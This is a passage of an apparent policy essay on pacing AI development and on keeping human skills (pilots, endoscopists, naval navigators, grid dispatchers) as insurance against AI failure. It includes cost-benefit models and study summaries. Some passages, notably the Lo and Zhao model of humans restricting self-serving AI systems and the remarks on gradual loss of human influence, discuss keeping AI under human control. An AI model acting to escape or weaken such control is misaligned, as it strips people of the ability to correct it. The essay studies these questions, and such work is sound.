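But Amodei wants to use much of the time for repair. Koh and Sanguanmoo cover this in an extension of their model, where a dangerous technology can become safe while people work on it, though more slowly at larger scales. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about how dangerous the technology was to begin with, so this benefit is separate from quasi-option value.

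Whether a year or two would be enough depends on how fast the learning and the repairs go. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two years without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance of one only from 20 per cent to 18.4 per cent. So the case for a short delay depends on research working much faster than waiting to see whether a disaster happens. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that it would. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with safety research, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

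The essay he was responding to, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), proposes laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can build its own successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Regulators would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to an adaptive cap, because the limit on capability would rise with evidence of safety.

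Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half, roughly what Amodei asked for in September. The real gain would probably be smaller, since companies could keep making progress with their older models.

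Another difficulty is that all three models have a single planner or regulator whose decisions cover everyone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. If a rival keeps scaling up, a country that slows down may give up the benefits of AI without gaining much time.

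### From amounts of technology to human roles

All of this concerns how much AI a society builds or uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. A human-role mandate instead restricts who may do a job, and a society can adopt either policy without the other. California's health insurers, for example, can use AI so long as a licensed professional decides what is medically necessary. A strict limit on new models would not keep dispatchers in their jobs if existing software could already replace them.

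Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors is the closest of the three models' policies to a mandate. It lends some support to reserving roles for people where a failure would do the most damage, and to lifting the restriction once the risk looks low enough. But the ban keeps the technology out of those sectors altogether, whereas a mandate can allow it with a person in charge.

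Dispatchers could run the grid while the software recommended an action for every decision, and the company could compare the recommendations with the dispatchers' choices. This would provide some of the benefits of learning by doing without dismissing anyone. The test would be imperfect because it would not show how the software performs when nobody is there to overrule it. If the dispatchers approved every recommendation, the company would also learn little about which mistakes they could have caught.

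Gans's model suggests that keeping people available can even be a reason to adopt AI faster. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of harm, a company that cannot undo the delegation should stay out, and staying out is worth 0. If the company can undo the delegation, full delegation is worth 4. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 over the two years for people who could take the work back. That is much less than the 20 in savings it would lose by keeping its whole crew at work, so on these figures the argument supports a small reserve rather than the full mandate.

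Acemoglu and Lensman's result about fast-growing technologies is harder to apply, because it requires the damage to grow with the technology's capabilities. That could happen if people lose their bargaining power to increasingly capable machines, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The result makes a weaker case for dispatchers, because the damage from a blackout depends mostly on how much people rely on electricity, and better software may cause fewer blackouts.

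Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, also treat the absence of bad news as good news. This seems reasonable for accidents and attacks, which people usually notice, but it is much less reasonable for a gradual loss of influence, which they might not notice. Twenty years without visible harm would be weak evidence that delegation was safe, and a rule that relaxed automatically after each such year could remove the protection while the harm was still building up.

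Finally, in the models the use of the technology cannot be undone, whereas the case for mandates usually concerns an irreversible loss of human skill. Either can happen without the other. A company could rely heavily on software and still pay for enough practice to keep its dispatchers competent. Another could switch its software off in an afternoon and find that nobody remembered how to run the grid. Finding out how quickly people lose such skills, and whether they can regain them, requires evidence from people who have stopped using them.

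## Pilots, endoscopists and naval navigators: can lost skill be recovered?

The case for keeping people in a role because nobody could bring them back later depends on a factual claim that covers several kinds of loss. A dispatcher who lets software run the grid for five years will get rusty. If the company also stops taking trainees, the skill will leave the profession when the last experienced dispatchers retire. The company might also remove its manual switches, throw away its written procedures or give up its legal permission to run the grid by hand, and then even a skilled crew could not take over. Practice might be enough for the rusty dispatcher, but a profession without trainees needs teachers, and a company without switches or permission needs money, time and approval.

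### Airline pilots

Airline pilots spend much of their time supervising automation that does what they once did by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a NASA simulator, each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

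The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. All 16 had learned early in their training to fly from the basic instruments, without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls). Only two said they still practised this at least sometimes. Yet on arrivals flown this way, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With everything automated, the figures were 0, 4 and 1. The difference was not statistically significant, though a test of 16 pilots could easily miss a real difference.

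They were much worse at keeping track of the flight. Normally a computer follows the route and moves the aircraft on from one point to the next. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart:

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---:|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 |
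| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Flying the published heading after breaking off the landing | 6 |
| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 |

Almost all the pilots remembered how to use the equipment. They made their errors later, when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

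The researchers also made some instruments give false readings, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots of the fault. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not work out what to do. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were working. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling readings did no better, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

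This split between control and judgement was already found in 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted, but their memory for procedures and their ability to spot abnormal situations declined. American rules fit this pattern when Casner and colleagues wrote. A pilot without passengers could fly by sight after almost two years away, but the limit for flying on instruments was six months. Limits on inactivity do little for airline pilots, however, because they fly constantly but leave this work to the computer.

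Supervising the computer did not reliably preserve the skill either. When the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about, it was unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight computer on and 5 per cent with it off. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With so few pilots, that can't show that inattention caused the loss of skill, but it is a reason to be cautious about any plan to keep dispatchers competent by having them watch software work.

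The study has two limits as evidence on irreversibility. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores to compare, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' strong early training. They also did not retrain anyone and test them again. They recommended more practice, perhaps on computer-based simulators, which other researchers had found useful for maintaining such skills. That is reasonable, but the experiment does not show how much practice a rusty pilot would need.

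### Endoscopists

Research on colonoscopy comes closer to measuring a change over time. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

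Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

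The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, a few months were enough to weaken a skill they had built over decades.

But other things changed at the same time. The trial assigned days at random only after the AI had arrived, so randomisation did not make the periods before and after comparable. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their first quarter had been unusually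 good.

Budzyń and colleagues disclosed these problems and still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against attributing the decline to AI alone.

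One of the study's results makes a change in patients more plausible as an explanation. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent when they worked unaided before it was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the doctors had lost only their ability to work alone, one would expect the AI to bring them back to at least their old level. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened.

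Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the decline as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a reliable tool does for them and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

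A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which is easier to record than the adenoma rate but less well validated:

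| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

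Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own trial had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors go back to working unaided. If so, a decision to delegate would be easier to reverse. But the trial did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so it could not have observed a decline followed by a recovery. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' results, and they may never have come to rely on it. The trial does not rule out a lasting loss either, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the fall among the Polish doctors.

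The suggestion about timing also fits poorly with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). For three years, doctors at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms did colonoscopies both with and without it, much as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

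The evidence that a few months of AI use harms trained doctors' skills is weak, and there is no evidence that any harm is permanent. Nobody has yet shown the same group of doctors losing a skill and getting it back.

### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation altogether. This is the skill of finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon, stars and planets with a hand-held instrument called a sextant. According to Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the academy in Annapolis had taught it for more than a century when it cut the main course in 1998. By then, GPS could place a ship within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within a mile and a half.

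Some lessons in celestial navigation continued for a few years. The Navy stopped teaching it to officer trainees at civilian universities in 2000. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, the academy removed the subject in 2006. The Navy also ended all celestial navigation training in the fleet that year.

In 2011 the Navy restored training for the officers who navigate its ships. The academy followed in 2015, when the Navy was also preparing a course for enlisted sailors. The main worry was that an enemy could attack the electronics. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, a deputy department chairman at the academy, told the Associated Press that the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". Arneson adds that worn-out equipment, electrical faults and satellite failures could also leave a ship without GPS, and that cyberattacks are not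 the most likely cause.

Much of what the Navy needed had survived. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help Annapolis rebuild its course. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, although people had asked for them when the course ended, and private yachtsmen had sustained a small market for new ones. There was also a standard textbook, *Dutton's Nautical Navigation*. Some serving officers had learned the skill before 2006, including Rogers, who had studied it for two weeks in 2004.

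Restoring the skill took little teaching time. Ship's officers at the Surface Warfare School in Rhode Island received 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, according to the magazine Ocean Navigator. In the earlier example, waiting was justified only if rebuilding skill would cost more than $50 million, and a 26-hour course for a control-room crew would cost far less than that.

But some of the restored training was very limited. The academy's new teaching was three hours of theory within a wider navigation course, and it did not include using a sextant. Some students got more practice on summer cruises or in the sailing team. The reports describe the Navy's courses but not how well its officers could find their position afterwards. They show that the Navy could restart the teaching, which is weaker evidence of recovered skill than a crew crossing an ocean without GPS would be.

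The Navy also had unusually good conditions for recovery. The gap in training for ship's navigators lasted only five years, the methods were in print, and the positions of the stars had barely changed. An electricity grid would probably change a lot during twenty years of software control, so the old manuals might describe a system that no longer existed. Replacing manual switches across a grid would also be harder than buying sextants.

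A longer gap would have been riskier. In the early 1980s a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded the Navigation Foundation to stay in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case GPS had to be switched off in a national emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak. It disbanded in 2002, and Carraway told the Associated Press that the old navigators had all died. The Navy could manage without them because other schools still taught the subject. The Coast Guard Academy had also dropped it, from 2005 to 2008, and later put it back, according to a 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. If every school had stopped teaching it for the same forty years, the textbooks would still have existed, but nobody would have had experience teaching from them.

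Even when lost skill can be recovered, it may come back too late. Five years may be soon enough when a threat grows slowly, but dispatchers have to respond to a blackout within hours. A company that can rebuild its crew's skill could therefore still need some people who are already competent.

### People who never learn the skill

The pilots and the Polish doctors had learned their work before automation took over part of it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes losing a skill one already has from "never-skilling", in which AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. Retraining an experienced person is probably easier than training someone who has never done the job, so applying the results for experienced people to their successors may be too optimistic.

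Casner and colleagues assume that pilots first master flying by hand, and they warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines put less emphasis on it in early training. The Norwegian trial does not settle the question for doctors either, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand.

Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) argues that the current gains from AI depend on people who learned their professions without it, and that employers are using up this expertise faster than they replace it. Firms hire fewer junior staff, and junior staff do less of the difficult work they would learn from. The commentary expects repair to cost much more if it begins twenty years from now, because fewer people would know how to do it. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that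 the tools that speed up senior programmers can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside experts.

These are arguments, and neither source measures the loss or tests a way to reverse it. But the claim about rising costs fits the Navy's experience, since living teachers helped keep the cost of its recovery low. The claim also suggests that the number of people still able to teach a skill is a better warning sign than the average performance of those who practise it, which could stay high until shortly before most of them retired.

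Preserving a skill in the next generation may not require every experienced worker to keep practising it. Brookings notes that when calculators became cheap, schools had children learn arithmetic by hand before using one. It recommends a similar order for AI, with periods of unaided work early in professional training and examinations without AI before licensing. It thinks AI calls for more caution than calculators did, because AI makes plausible mistakes and often frames the problem as well as solving it. A company that followed this advice would lose some output from its trainees, but it could let software do most of the routine work.

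### Losing the authority to take work back

The Navy brought back its training in celestial navigation because the people in charge could order it. The Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer, directed the change, and the Navy added celestial navigation to the skills it required of officers. GPS had replaced a method of finding a ship's position, but the admirals had kept all their authority. Similarly, the Norwegian doctors went back to working unaided in the last phase of the trial, and nothing in the system could have stopped them.

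Kulveit and colleagues fear a different kind of loss, in which people can no longer influence their government. Teachers and textbooks may still exist, but the public cannot make anyone use them. The government may also see no need to use them, whereas the Navy had a strong reason to restore its training because it could lose ships.

The Navy's experience somewhat supports Sienicki and Sienicki's objection to the claim of permanence, because it is evidence that an organisation can recover some ability to work without a system even after it has stopped training people. But throughout those years the Navy kept the right to decide and a chain of command that could carry out the decision, so its experience cannot show how a society would regain either.

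## A reserve of human skill as insurance against AI failure

Rebuilding a lost skill takes time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect the decisions people make before it takes effect. A society that wants protection during that gap has to keep paying for competent people even in years when it doesn't need them.

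*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. The reserve is meant to address both deskilling and supersession, in which AI develops abilities beyond those of any human expert. Its aim is "strategic resilience", a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI.

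The reserve would consist of selected technical skills, not every skill that machines take over. The proposal leaves to further research which threats to prepare for, how to measure the skills, and which policies would maintain them. Without those answers, a legislator cannot tell how many dispatchers to keep or what they should be able to do.

Supersession is the harder trend to insure against. Practice can preserve what a dispatcher already knows, but it helps little if software has rearranged the grid so that no person, however well trained, could run it. The company would then have to pay for engineering as well as wages, because it would also need a simpler way of operating that people can manage, perhaps one that supplies hospitals and water pumps while other customers wait.

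### What the premium has to buy

A simple test compares the yearly premium with the loss the fallback can be expected to prevent. The premium is worth paying if it is no more than

*p* × *e* × *L* × (1 + *k*)

Here *p* is the yearly chance that the AI fails, *L* is the loss if nobody can take over, and *e* is the share of that loss the human fallback would prevent. The last term, *k*, is the extra amount a risk-averse society will pay to avoid a rare, large loss.

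In the invented control room, keeping the dispatchers costs $10 million a year. Suppose the software has a 2 per cent chance of serious failure each year, the resulting blackout would cost $750 million, the dispatchers would prevent 60 per cent of that, and *k* is 0.25:

0.02 × 0.6 × $750 million × 1.25 = $11.25 million

The mandate passes, but not by much. Changing one number at a time shows how easily it could fail:

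| Assumption changed | Value of the dispatchers, $ million a year | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 11.25 | Yes |
| Society is not risk-averse (*k* = 0) | 9.0 | No |
| Dispatchers prevent half the loss | 9.4 | No |
| The chance of failure is 1 per cent | 5.6 | No |
| The blackout costs $1.5 billion | 22.5 | Yes |

The allowance for risk aversion decides the original case, so it needs a justification. People will pay more than the average loss for insurance because a dollar matters more when they have few left. Under the common assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a *k* of 0.25 makes sense here only if the blackout's victims would lose more than a quarter of their wealth. If a large country shared the $750 million loss evenly, each person would lose a few dollars and *k* would be close to zero. A defender of the mandate would have to show that the loss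 would fall heavily on a few people, or that the blackout would do more than $750 million in harm.

A company can at least test what share of the loss dispatchers would prevent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes measuring how well people detect errors with and without their usual tools, and using training records to determine how long it takes to train replacements. It warns that good average performance does not guarantee adequate performance during an interruption. Its method covers errors specified in advance and failures that people recognise when they happen, so it suits a blackout better than a slow drift in the software's judgement.

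The test also gives part of an answer to the charge that insurance would justify any premium. With the same probabilities, a mandate costing $10 billion a year would need to protect against a loss of about $667 billion. Someone could claim a loss that large, but would then have to defend the figure. (Losses that include mass death raise further problems, which Jones's calculation takes up.)

### Could a second AI system replace the dispatchers?

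The company might prefer to buy a second AI system that takes over when the first one fails. If this cuts the yearly chance of losing automated control from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the dispatchers are worth only about $2.8 million a year, far less than the mandate costs.

That figure assumes the second system would work in three out of four cases where the first failed. If the two always failed together, the chance of losing both would stay at 2 per cent and the dispatchers would still be worth $11.25 million. On these figures, the mandate is justified only if at least 89 per cent of the first system's failures would also disable the second.

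There are reasons to expect AI systems to share some failures. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, note that copies of an AI system may share model weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so one shock can hit many of them. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, argue that AI systems tend to fail together in novel, hostile or highly ambiguous conditions, and that human roles supply a backup that does not share those failures. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US Is Not Built For War Or Peace* (2026) describes a small power cut in San Francisco that darkened traffic signals and stalled dozens of driverless Waymo cars, which blocked junctions until tow trucks arrived. Spare cars with the same weakness would not have helped, because the same power cut would have stalled them too.

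But 89 per cent is hard to reach, and the company can lower the overlap by buying a different model from another supplier and running it on separate hardware. People can share a weakness too. Most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study trusted a faulty altimeter. Dispatchers who rely on the same sensors and screens as the software might also fail when it does, so a defender of the mandate needs evidence about which failures would leave dispatchers able to do the job.

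### How better AI changes the value of a fallback

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, show that whether human backup becomes less valuable as AI improves depends on the kind of improvement. Their model separates capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, from reliability, which is how often it works.

In the model, a firm employs a worker who is less productive than the AI but does the job alone when the AI fails. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker, which is called engagement. More engagement lowers current output but builds or preserves the worker's skill for later.

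The first case is a worker who cannot leave for another employer. In the last period the firm does not engage the worker, since there is no later period in which the skill could be useful. In the first period it aims for a level of future skill just high enough to be useful when the AI fails, because more skilled workers command higher wages. It engages the least-skilled workers most, since they have the most to learn and cost less to bring up to that level.

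Greater reliability lowers that target, and lowers *p* in the insurance test, because the firm will need the worker less often. Greater capability changes neither, because how well the AI performs when it works doesn't affect what a worker can do when it has stopped. This assumes the task stays the same. If a more capable AI leads the company to run a more complicated grid, the dispatchers might prevent a smaller share of the loss.

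Reliability has a second effect, because workers get less practice when the AI rarely fails. In the model, a worker's skill stays constant if engagement equals

*γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn and *γ* is how fast they lose skill. Singh and colleagues use 0.5 for learning and 0.3 for loss in their illustrations. With those rates, a worker whose AI fails 45 per cent of the time keeps the same skill at an engagement level of about 57 per cent. If the AI fails 5 per cent of the time, the level rises to 92 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is 98 per cent.

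When an AI system is reliable, a company needs people less but has to involve them more to keep them useful. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that people learn best from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails. A company could weaken this link between reliability and involvement by arranging practice that doesn't depend on real failures.

If workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages, however, each firm can attract people by offering a job that teaches them more. This gives it a reason to engage workers even in the last period. It also has a reason to favour those who are already nearly as good as the AI, because engaging them loses less output and their extra skill is worth more on the labour market. Investment can therefore shift from the least-skilled workers to the most-skilled, and beginners might get too little practice to replace the reserve's present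 members when they leave.

More capable AI now increases engagement, because the worker has more to learn. More reliable AI can raise or lower it. In one of the numerical examples, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, a failure rate no grid operator would tolerate. Once AI is highly reliable, further improvements in reliability reduce engagement, because each hour of work with the AI builds less skill.

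### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a more alarming result with a model of a whole population. Let *H* be human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of work people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, at rate *α*. People learn only from the work they still do themselves (1 − *D*), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets them relearn very slowly from almost no skill. The second part is forgetting, at rate *β*, and it increases with delegation.

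If we ignore *ε* and hold delegation fixed, capability settles at 1 − (*β* ÷ *α*) × *D* ÷ (1 − *D*), or at zero if that is negative. If people forget at a tenth of the rate at which they learn, capability settles at 0.9 when half the work is delegated, 0.6 at 80 per cent and 0.1 at 90 per cent. The same increase in delegation therefore lowers capability far more when people have little practice left.

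In the full model, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Losing skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill. Park and colleagues simulated this with 100 individuals and varied the AI's capability on the same scale from 0 to 1. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, people kept more than 0.8 of their own. At 0.85 they kept 0.594, and at 0.90 only 0.162. The steepest fall was near 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a critical threshold. Its position ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 as they varied the assumptions.

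They then added a rule that people do some of their work without AI, with the AI's capability set at 0.90. Without the rule, people retained 0.159 of full capability, which already reflected some practice because the AI was unavailable 5 per cent of the time. Doing 20 per cent of the work unaided raised the figure to 0.305, and doing 40 per cent raised it to 0.528.

The increase from 0.159 to 0.305 is 92 per cent, but it starts from a very low level. Park and colleagues write in their introduction that a 20 per cent rule would preserve most human capability, but in their simulation people keep less than a third of it. Only the 40 per cent rule raised the population above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient.

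These results come from a model, and nobody has observed a population crossing such a threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting, but that the threshold is a hypothesis that follows from the form of the equations. In those equations, a state where people do everything themselves remains stable until AI matches full human capability. The simulation shows an earlier collapse, at 0.85, because random variation tips some people into dependence.

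The evidence for the rates is thin as well. Each of the four rates comes from a single measured decline, and one of these, the Polish colonoscopy result, may have had other causes. For pilots, the model treats a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent fall in average ability. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but the average score in wealthy countries fell only from 500 to 472 over two decades, and such a gradual decline is little evidence of whether a sudden drop would come later.

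Park and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty of recovery when they write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice. When they raised *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell from 77.8 to 28 of the model's time units. They suggest that training programmes, documents and apprenticeships would keep *ε* high, which fits the Navy's experience.

### Why a company might not buy the insurance

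If the dispatchers are worth $11.25 million a year and cost $10 million, firms would sometimes employ them without being legally required to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that in high-consequence work, careful monitoring of AI can cost so much that using a human is cheaper. Singh and colleagues' mobile workers give firms another private reason to keep people involved.

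The most obvious reason for a law is that customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. If the company valued the protection in the same way but bore only a third of the loss, the dispatchers would be worth $3.75 million to it, and it would dismiss them. It would keep them voluntarily only if it bore at least 89 per cent of the loss. Making the company liable for its customers' losses could correct this without a mandate, though liability gives little incentive to a company that would go bankrupt before paying in full.

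Companies may also misjudge the losses they do bear. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, of the Santander banking group's AI laboratory, argue that standard calculations of the return on automation leave out lost know-how, lost resilience, future regulation and lost public trust. They propose scoring each job on all four before automating it. The laboratory's own experts set the weights by judgement rather than measurement. In one example, a loan-approval job has no manual fallback, a poor record of spotting new threats and three other systems depending on it. It still passes the check for loss of resilience, scoring about 0.61 against a limit of 0.70. A company that adopted the method might therefore still automate jobs that society would want to protect.

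Skilled workers can also leave. In Singh and colleagues' model, when workers give little weight to how much a job will teach them, firms that might lose them invest no more in skill than a single firm would, and usually less. In one example with two identical firms, one engages its workers fully, while the other doesn't engage its workers at all and later draws on the skill its rival has built. The second firm earns more, at 7.732 per worker compared with 7.465. The AI in this example fails 72 per cent of the time at first and 48 per cent later, so the example illustrates a possibility and does not predict what grid companies would do. But two neighbouring companies could each be tempted to rely on hiring dispatchers the other had trained, and a rule that bound both would remove that temptation.

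Lo and Zhao give a reason to think that competition could preserve too little independence even if everyone's preparation paid off in the long run. In an appendix they model natural selection among humans. Being able to manage without AI reduces reproduction by a fraction *c*, but when the AI fails, which happens with probability *p* in each human generation, only independent people reproduce. If a share *f* of a lineage is independent, its long-run growth rate is

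*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

This is highest when *f* = *p* ÷ *c*, or when *f* = 1 if *p* is greater than *c*. If independence reduces fitness by 30 per cent, selection favours a population in which 40 per cent are independent when failures occur in 12 per cent of generations, and 10 per cent when they occur in 3 per cent. The share never reaches zero, because a lineage with no independent members would die out at the first failure.

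People also need independence from AI to control it. In the model, humans can restrict the copying of AI systems that act only for themselves, and this power grows with the share of people who can manage without AI. In one example, at least 40 per cent of people must be independent for compliant systems to outgrow the others. More reliable AI would lower the share below that level, even though each lineage was responding well to its own risks. Lo and Zhao conclude that stronger control may require institutions that preserve more independence than individual incentives support.

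This result concerns births over human generations, not competition between companies. Applying it to companies requires assuming that those with dispatchers grow more slowly in ordinary years and that those without them go under when the software fails. But governments often rescue electricity suppliers, which customers cannot easily do without. Expecting a rescue would further weaken a company's reason to prepare. However, companies can watch a rival fail and change course within a year, which the lineages in the model cannot do. The analogy supports some public rule about preparedness, but it doesn't show that the rule should reserve permanent jobs.

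### Practice without permanent jobs

A critic of the mandate can accept the argument so far and still object that the mandate is the wrong form of insurance. Society needs people who can take over if AI fails, and regular practice might supply them at a much lower cost than full-time jobs.

Employers and regulators already have several ways to preserve human skill. Singh and colleagues list settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that workers must handle before they can use AI, and rules that make workers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The oil company Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before using AI on it. Park and colleagues compare deliberate practice to fire drills, and note that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends more manual flying when pilots have little else to do.

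Neither Singh and colleagues nor Park and colleagues compare the cost of such practice with that of permanent jobs, but the control room gives a rough idea. Suppose the company moves its dispatchers to other useful work and brings them back to make a fifth of the decisions by hand. It gives up the $250 saving on 8,000 decisions, which comes to $2 million a year. Suppose also that the share of a loss the dispatchers could prevent equals the capability retained in Park and colleagues' simulation. This is a large assumption, and only the full mandate keeps the original figure of 60 per cent:

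| Decisions made by hand | Cost, $ million a year | Share of loss prevented | Value, $ million a year | Value minus cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.159 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 per cent | 2 | 0.305 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 per cent | 4 | 0.528 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| All (the full mandate) | 10 | 0.600 | 11.25 | 1.25 |

Practice is clearly the better option on these figures. Moving from the 40 per cent programme to the full mandate costs another $6 million a year and adds less than $1.4 million of protection. The full-time crew would have to prevent about 85 per cent of the loss to do as well as the 40 per cent programme. The mandate passed the earlier test only because that test compared it with no protection at all.

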